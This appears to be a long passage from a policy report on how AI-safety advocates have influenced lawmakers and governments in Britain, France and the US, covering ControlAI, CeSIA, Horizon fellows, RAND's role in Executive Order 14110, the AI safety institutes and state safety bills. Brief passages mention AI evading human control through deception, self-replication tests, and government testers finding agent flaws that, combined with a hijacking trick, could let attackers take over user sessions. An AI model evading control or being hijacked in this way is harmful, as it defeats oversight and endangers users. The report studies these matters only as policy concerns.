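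ControlAI asks the lawmakers it briefs to sign its short *Campaign Statement*, which notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It says that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems." About one in three lawmakers in the early briefings supported the statement, although people had warned ControlAI that lawmakers would never support such strong wording. It may be easier to sign than it looks, because signatories are repeating other people's warning about extinction and asking the government for something it has already promised.

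By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Dividing signatures by meetings gives 78 percent, which overstates how often meetings led to signatures because some lawmakers signed by email or before their meeting started. ControlAI excludes these lawmakers and those who already supported it, and reports that 48.5 percent of the rest signed. If that rate held across 160 meetings, briefings produced just under 80 signatures, and more than 45 came from lawmakers who had not needed a briefing. The rate also excludes lawmakers who ignored or declined an invitation, who were probably less sympathetic than those who accepted.

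About three full-time employees did this work. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest, at roughly 94 lawmakers a year. Volunteers who collaborate with ControlAI made the comparison, and ControlAI could comment on a draft. The comparison also mixes different kinds of lawmaker, and only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, or 35 a year. The climate group Zero Hour recruited MPs at about the same rate, and the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 in about a year. But both worked on issues that MPs already knew well, and the People's Pledge began when 61 percent of the public wanted a referendum.

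Parliament has discussed superintelligence more since the briefings began. The House of Lords held two debates on it in January 2026. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, used its advice to draft an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

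In September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by getting around human authorities. It would also restrict work leading towards such systems, punish offenders with large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It had little chance of becoming law because it was a private member's bill without government support.

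More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October the government was still struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

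ControlAI clearly influenced what Parliament discussed, since nobody else would have introduced the bill it wrote. It has not yet changed the law. Lawmakers' concern also had other sources. A member of the House of Lords cited a warning from the head of the security service MI5 when asking the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave lawmakers another reason to worry.

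A long list of signatures can also hide different aims. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*) that success would mean officially recognizing superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, but also investing heavily in Britain's own AI, because the country was falling behind. A government could make that investment without restricting the most dangerous research.

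The campaign's main weakness is that ministers control most of Parliament's time, and most of the people ControlAI meets are not ministers. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office and presented a draft bill to it. But from late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, according to official disclosures compiled by lgonza. In the department responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered others by almost nine to one. The European Commission's records also show an imbalance toward industry. The number of meetings does not prove that companies changed ministers' decisions, because ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies.

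ControlAI uses the same method abroad. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and Canada's parliament then held several hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 politicians in Britain and the United States were proposing bans on superintelligent AI. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on such bans, but its part in the American proposal is unclear.

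### CeSIA's quiet advice to officials

Segerie describes a quieter approach in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), based on his work at CeSIA. When he was new to policy work, he mostly used what he calls the bazooka, making all his urgent points whatever the official wanted to discuss. He later learned to be a "useful assistant", who asks what the official is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if the subject has little to do with catastrophic risk. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the advocate's main concern. By then the advocate is a trusted adviser and can speak more freely.

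Segerie thinks the bazooka is acceptable in a parliament, where an advocate who annoys one member can try hundreds of others. It is much riskier in a ministry, where the few people who matter all know each other.

Segerie prefers to work with ministries in France because the European Union has already passed the main AI law, which leaves French members of parliament less to decide. The president's office sets the long-term direction and shapes any international summit that France hosts. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does, what France asks for at the G7 and whether France supports changes to the EU's AI Act. Segerie would therefore rather brief two or three advisers than try to persuade the whole parliament. If CeSIA had three times as many staff, he would assign a third of them to parliamentary work like ControlAI's. He thinks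 ControlAI's plan makes more sense in Britain, where the prime minister comes from Parliament and MPs can force the government to act.

For the same reason, CeSIA also approaches international bodies, where government officials make most decisions. Segerie says a working group at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was drafting a report on red lines that covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave, and almost entirely left out loss of control. He says CeSIA objected and wrote a section on AI behaviour, which the group accepted. Readers can check that the section is in the report, but they have only Segerie's word that CeSIA wrote it. Writing a section is a larger contribution than adding questions to the G7's Hiroshima questionnaire, which CeSIA also did, but the report is not binding.

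CeSIA also introduces people to each other. When Yoshua Bengio was in Paris, it spent less than a day arranging an interview for him with Hugo Travers, France's most-followed news YouTuber. More than 600,000 people watched it. Segerie admires AI Safety Connect, which holds large events alongside international AI summits. Its organisers invite officials to hear speakers such as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain. This way, officials can hear a blunt warning without the organisers having to give it themselves.

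Outsiders can rarely judge the quality of quiet advice, as the commenter from the French field pointed out to Segerie. The commenter also argued that trusted advisers might slow change down, because their access depends on being agreeable, which gives them a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. The commenter wanted advocates to explain openly what they believe and why, so that officials would trust them for being right instead of for offering political cover. Segerie partly agrees. He thinks an adviser who never states the real danger risks becoming a sycophant, but he would let the adviser decide when to state it.

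Access to ministries can also be lost when a government changes, and France will elect a new president in 2027. Segerie considers legislatures and public pressure slower but more durable. Elections can weaken support in a legislature too. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives' heavy defeat in the 2024 general election. One party's defeat would hurt ControlAI less because its supporters come from several parties.

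Good relations in Paris also do little to change American policy. Segerie says US opposition was the main obstacle in several international forums over the 18 months before he wrote, and that much of CeSIA's strategy would have to wait if the opposition continued until 2028. He thinks people with access to the White House should prioritize advising it quietly.

### Advocates who leave out the risk

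Segerie says that staff at some think tanks discuss extinction freely with him, but that almost all of these think tanks are vaguer about it in public. To see how often anyone raises such risks, CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a consultation open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

| Term or subject | Submissions | Share |
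|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

The search matched exact words, so it missed people who described the danger differently. A reader used an AI model to check every submission for concerns about loss of control or similar dangers, and it found them in 108, or 7 percent. Segerie accepted that his search for "takeover" was too narrow. He then examined 64 submissions that CeSIA's own tool had flagged as discussing AI that pursues its own goals, and found about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. Loss of control was a minority concern, but much more common than the single mention of "takeover" suggests. Explicit warnings about human survival were very rare.

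Segerie attributes the rarity of these warnings to self-censorship, but the count doesn't measure what the writers privately believe. Some openly disagree with him and leave out warnings about extinction because they have other priorities. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, wanted "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat" and more attention to human accountability and legal liability. CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international network on digital rights, asked the UN to look beyond dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy.

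A joint letter is better evidence of self-censorship, because Segerie knew several of the organisations behind it. About ten civil society groups wrote to an international consultation, and most of them had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that Segerie started. The letter referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA pushed for the letter to name the risks and hesitated for two weeks over whether to sign. It then refused and sent its own submission, which named them. CeSIA has softened its own message too, by removing the page about risks when it redesigned its website. Segerie now regrets removing it.

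The groups wanted the letter to gain them access to senior officials, and feared that officials who disagreed with one named risk would dismiss it without reading the rest. Segerie considers this a defensible bet about that particular audience. Naming the worst risk could also end conversations in global policy circles. After an AI summit in Delhi, the policy writer Dean Ball reported that people in those circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI and see "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an American imperialist idea.

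The Global Call demanded red lines without saying what they should be, and Segerie defended that omission. Including a specific red line would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project", Segerie wrote, and even the core team could not agree on the wording. But the Call did describe the dangers of AI that surpasses people. Governments can negotiate a remedy that a text leaves out, but they have no reason to start negotiating if it doesn't describe the danger.

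A more open way to avoid the subject is to choose policies that are useful for other reasons. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends proposals that both reduce AI risk and truly serve a government's existing goals. One of her examples is preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which a government needs to do anyway and which would also help it notice signs of worse threats. She warns against presenting a safety policy under false pretences. An official who later learns an advocate's real motive may stop trusting that advocate.

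Such proposals can win support from officials who doubt that AI could cause extinction. But Segerie points out that if officials adopt a measure without understanding the reason for it, nobody will defend it once it becomes inconvenient. They may also deal only with the risks they already accept. After Mythos, officials he met became concerned about cyber risk but not about loss of control. A recent G7 ministerial declaration mentioned cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Segerie counts as progress, but it left out loss of control.

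ControlAI's results suggest that frank warnings hurt advocates less than many of them fear, at least with lawmakers who agree to a meeting. The results are weaker evidence about officials who have to negotiate a text with dozens of governments.

### Evidence in public comments

In the United States, anyone can also send evidence to a federal agency without getting a meeting. Before it makes a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined what evidence people supplied in this way. It collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, including only proposals and requests that had led to a government response such as a report. Removing short comments, duplicates and a few other kinds of file left 2,664.

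An AI model extracted the sources that each comment cited. The researchers checked its output against 101 documents they had marked by hand. Its scores, which penalise both missed and wrongly identified citations, ranged from 0.81 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant, since longer comments cite more sources.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many, universities 2.4 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and civil society groups more than three times as many. Businesses may leave some of the citing of sources to their trade associations, which cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did.

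Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information nobody else can match, which is one theory of regulatory capture. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen an official's range of options, and businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for one. These labels go further than their data, because they counted citations without examining how commenters used them. A group that wants a ban can cite fifty papers that all support it. They also did not separate AI safety groups from the rest of civil society.

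Several kinds of organisation relied heavily on their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, 5 percent of those in this part of the analysis, made 55 percent of all self-citations. Thirteen of them were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

The study could not measure whether any of this evidence changed a decision, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But Alexander Love, who analysed 854 federal rules, found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time when they cited a comment. He argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court.

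## Safety specialists in government posts

Specialists inside a government can help write rules that outsiders can only comment on. Since 2021, funders of AI safety work have paid to train specialists and place them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Others have joined advisory boards or government AI institutes. Almost none of these posts includes the power to make binding decisions.

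### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the main placement scheme with ties to the AI safety community. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, this nonprofit trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments or think tanks. It grew out of a fellowship that Open Philanthropy started. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 for that year's group. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

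Similar programs predate Horizon. The nonprofit TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has long done the same with scientists. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in President Biden's science office.

The senator or agency head makes the decisions, and senior staff normally supervise the fellow. But congressional offices have few people who understand AI, so a fellow may draft a bill and explain to the senator what it would do. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for three senators who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation. Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing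 that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI, but Congress never passed the proposal.

It is hard to tell what any one fellow has changed. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. His office did not answer when a reporter asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final version.

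Fellowships may affect fellows' careers more than they affect particular bills. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation for donors, says that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Some fellows would probably have gone into government anyway, since people who apply for a policy fellowship already want such a career.

### RAND and the executive order of 2023

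Think-tank researchers can influence a text more than a fellow can if officials ask them for a draft. The most important case is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do within the powers Congress has given them, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

Six weeks earlier, Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked in Biden's White House, had given a Senate subcommittee a list of six requests. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) asked the government to monitor every stage of building powerful AI, from the chips to the release. He also asked for controls on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, because AI might help someone design a dangerous virus. The table compares his list with the order's section on safety and security in the Federal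 Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

| Alstott's request | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large jobs | Required reports on clusters, but planned customer checks only for foreigners |
| Developers must protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Required developers to report their protections, without setting a minimum |
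| Independent assessors must review such models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Required developers to report their own test results, and gave nobody the power to hold a model back |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing in this section |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must check their customers | Ordered a framework to encourage such checks |
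| Sellers must screen orders for dangerous sequences | Ordered standards, and required federally funded researchers to buy from sellers that follow them |

Senator Ted Cruz told RAND in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The order covered most of the same subjects, but it usually required only reporting where Alstott had recommended a duty to be safe. The largest difference, shown in the third row, is that the order contained nothing like the proposal Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches.

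Both texts set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which according to Alstott was several times more than anyone had used to train a model. The reporting rule was therefore aimed at future models and required little of companies at first. The order also required reports on clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10²⁶ operations.

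The order also addressed loss of control, a danger that concerns the AI safety community more than most other advocates. It defined a risky model partly by whether the model could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies had to report the results of any self-replication tests they had run.

According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and had worked particularly on the section on safety. Days before the signing, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told staff at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a coming executive action. A spokesperson later described RAND's work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s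 Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND defended such work as part of its ordinary job of sharing research with policymakers. Liberty Nation quotes an AI researcher from Politico's report who disagreed and said that RAND had become an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions instead of helping officials with their own.

This is stronger evidence of influence than advocates can usually offer, because it includes drafts as well as a matching threshold. The threshold alone would be weaker evidence, because if Alstott was already helping with the order when he testified, his testimony may have repeated what officials had decided.

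The White House would probably have issued an order even without RAND. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a 2023 profile of the White House aide Bruce Reed, says that he led the creation of the order and had come to distrust large technology companies. The White House had also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023. RAND more likely influenced the contents of the safety section, such as the reporting rule and the measures on gene synthesis.

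Alstott's testimony also affected Senator Mitt Romney, who said that it and other testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The following April, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024), he and three colleagues proposed a framework for preventing extreme AI risks. They cited the order as reflecting the same concern about catastrophe. Congress did not turn the framework into law.

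### What survived the repeal

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report training runs and clusters. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it, so the duty, the most demanding part of the order, lasted less than fifteen months.

Other parts of the order lasted longer. The technical guidance it had commissioned was already public, so companies could keep using it. Trump's repeal also did not cover the national security memorandum on AI that the order had called for, which Biden signed in October 2024. The memorandum set policy towards frontier AI and gave tasks to many agencies, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. In May 2025 Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework for screening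 gene synthesis orders, and two months later his AI Action Plan proposed requiring federally funded institutions to use sellers that screen. The plan also kept a role for the American AI institute in testing models for national security risks.

The surviving measures either had support from people who care about national security or required little of AI companies. The rule that made the companies hand over information had less of this support, required more of the companies, and depended on a president who wanted it.

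By May 2026 Trump's advisers were close to bringing back several of Biden's policies, according to Fortune (2026). They had prepared an order under which the government would vet new models before release if companies agreed. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that the draft put off deciding what to do when a model did badly. Trump abandoned the signing on 21 May, and Axios (2026) published the draft the next day. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had both lobbied Trump not to sign. A few well-connected opponents could stop a voluntary scheme within days, whereas the safety community's experts had needed months of drafting to get a reporting rule under Biden.

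In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht explains why expert advice lost its effect after 2023. In 2023, politicians knew that they did not understand AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it, and many also accepted those experts' view of the risks. Later, politicians had formed their own opinions and could look up which side an adviser had taken in earlier fights. He adds that Republicans saw AI safety as a Democratic cause, though Democrats did little to defend it when Trump repealed the order. His account fits the American record well, but it explains less about why Trump's advisers returned to model testing in 2026, when few politicians were probably learning about AI for the first time.

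### The charge of capture

In October 2023, Politico accused Open Philanthropy of building a network that was pushing Washington to focus on distant dangers instead of present ones such as bias and misinformation. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given money to RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Horizon. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest.

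When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, he also held the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state AI laws, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In November, Sacks made a broader accusation, attributing public distrust of AI to a billion-dollar campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors linked to effective altruism, Fortune (2025) reported.

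In March 2026 Sacks conceded that Anthropic might be acting out of conviction rather than to shut out competitors. He still called the result regulatory capture, arguing that requiring companies to get permission to release models or sell chips would protect the largest of them. His remarks appear on the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their beliefs about AI risk and lets the offices that host them direct their work. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, argued that the rules it favoured would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic most, since smaller companies don't build the models the rules would cover. Moskovitz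 promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his own charity.

The critics' best point is about openness, since a senator reading a fellow's memo could not easily have known what the funder looked for in fellows or what Alstott was proposing to congressional staff. In April 2023 Alstott sent several people a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked them to keep it and his name "off the public internet". RAND said that the document was unfinished. In an August 2022 description of the fellowship, Open Philanthropy said it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised to value ideological diversity. Horizon's page about the programme no longer included that wording when Politico looked.

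The claim that money bought particular policies is harder to support. One of the critics' main examples is Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher who helped design Biden's limits on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, then a White House official, hired him under the 1970 act. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder, but the documents show that the federal government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan's salary each month. Buchanan says he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. National security officials had their own reasons to restrict China's access to chips, so donors' support for the policy doesn't show that they caused it.

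Sacks also claimed that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. His post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Some of the staff did join Anthropic, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute. But Pirate Wires, a publication often critical of Biden's approach, found that most of his top AI officials had moved to universities and think tanks.

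The policy outcomes are evidence against the strong version of the charge. Licensing was the policy that would most clearly have favoured the leading companies, but neither Congress nor Biden adopted it. The companies also disagreed about it. Altman had asked Congress for licences, while Clark said in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners". The executive order addressed present risks as well as distant ones, with separate principles on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The reporting rule was revoked on the first day of a new administration, which would be unlikely if the safety network had captured policy. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said the AI safety lobby was angry about its lost influence (Fortune, 2025).

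The network had real influence over one section of an order, under an administration that welcomed its help. Voters could reasonably object that they did not know who had paid for that influence. But the network mostly secured information for the government, which is an unlikely goal for an industry trying to shut out rivals.

### Who sat on the official bodies

If safety specialists had taken over Washington, they should have dominated its advisory bodies. Company leaders did so instead.

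In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed AI Insight Forums with more than 150 guests in total. More than twenty people attended the first one, and at least ten of them, including Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, ran or had run large technology companies. Union and civil rights leaders also attended, and Raji was one of the few academics. At least two Horizon fellows were there as Senate staff.

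The AI safety community had its best chance at a December forum on "doomsday scenarios". Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, spoke there, as did the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the venture capitalist Martin Casado, who both thought such fears were exaggerated. The forums had no power to pass legislation. Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024 that proposed $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most questions of regulation to Senate committees.

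Biden's order had also told the Department of Homeland Security to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. It started in April 2024 with these members:

| Background | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia, Delta Air Lines |
| Civil society and think tanks | 5 | Center for Democracy and Technology, Brookings Institution |
| Government | 3 | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle |
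| Universities | 1 | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford |

Companies held 59 percent of the seats. Amodei was the only member with roots in the AI safety community, and he ran a company that the board might give advice about. The board needed some industrial experience because it dealt with AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, but this does not explain why it had only one academic. The board could advise the department but not give orders to any company. It published voluntary recommendations in November 2024. Two months later the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees.

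The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), Trump's main advisory body on technology, leans further towards business. Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) counts one scientist among Trump's first 13 appointees and says the others come largely from big technology companies and cryptocurrency. The group campaigns against corporate influence, but its count is easy to check. Sacks co-chairs the council, and Trump has since asked it for a report on the risks of AI.

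In 2023, the advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce had seven members, including Bengio, Paul Christiano and senior security officials. None of them ran a frontier company. That autumn, Politico wrote that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated British work on advanced AI.

### The British institute

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million to help the country build and adopt safe AI. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Rishi Sunak hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

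Leicht credits repeated meetings between Sunak and prominent safety advocates for both the institute and the summit, but this may overstate their role in creating the institute. The taskforce was announced a month before the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and before Sunak's best-known meeting with the heads of AI companies, so Britain would probably have had some such body anyway. Over the following months, the taskforce's purpose shifted from building British AI towards testing AI for danger. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair. He was an investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, became its research chief. Safety specialists therefore gained control of what the institute studied, which is more power than most advisers get.

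Other governments copied the model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all did technical work on advanced AI, centred on safety tests, and had no regulatory powers. Some analysts feared that the institutes would neglect fairness and bias, or become less impartial by working so closely with companies.

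Political interest in AI safety had cooled by February 2025, when governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the meeting he was not there to talk about AI safety. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its staff and went on studying weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

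Whittlestone points out that such institutes also help governments that care more about growth or defence, because their tests show where the technology is going. This probably helped the British institute survive both the 2024 change of government and its change of name. Its budget helped too, because a government can more easily drop a dozen advisers than a laboratory that its security services use.

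### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department, in November 2023. Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024, advising the government on tests of models that his own research had helped make possible. In 2024 the institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million in funding, and Congress had not passed a law to protect it.

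Kelly left in February 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's leadership was too unstable for its work. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had hired a director in April and fired him within days (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent agency has since run it on an acting basis. The centre still receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

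Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months before, the Commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

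Critics fear that officials could now change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry or the president. Others think the centre could gain money and attention. Both could happen, because an adviser working near the president's staff has better access than one in a Commerce Department laboratory, but more reason to avoid giving offence. The centre had stopped publishing its test results before the move, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

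### What testing access bought

At Bletchley Park in 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should test new models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given the British institute access for such testing. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute. The two institutes then jointly tested new models from both companies before release.

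These tests led to fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The government testers influenced OpenAI in the strict sense wherever they found a flaw that the company would not have found as quickly by itself, and they had skills and classified knowledge that companies lack.

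The repairs also helped the companies, which don't want strangers to hijack their products. This may be why OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The arrangement would face a harder test if an institute found a model too dangerous to release. Neither institute can block a release, so the institute would have to persuade the company, persuade a minister or the president to act, or publish a warning. The British institute still publishes research and some test results. CAISI has stopped publishing for now, so it depends on the company and the White House to act.

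Testing also teaches officials what to require later, and a government that has tested models for three years knows more about this than one that starts after a disaster. But officials need a law or an order to turn that knowledge into a requirement, and the American draft of May 2026 would have postponed even deciding what should happen to a model that failed.

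## Safety bills in California, New York and Congress

Companies can withdraw from a testing agreement, so advocates have also tried to write safety duties into law. Their first big attempt, California's SB 1047, failed in 2024. California passed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The table compares SB 1047 as legislators passed it with the final versions of the two laws.

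| | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) | RAISE Act (signed December 2025, amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Write one before training, publish it, follow it, and be able to shut the model down | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
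| Testing | Test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and do not release a model that poses one | Publish a summary of the company's own risk assessments | Publish a summary of the company's own risk assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No new liability for harm | No new liability for harm |
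| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

### SB 1047 and what Anthropic asked for

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help write it and campaign for it. According to Wiener's office, they included Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the one-sentence statement on extinction; and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI.

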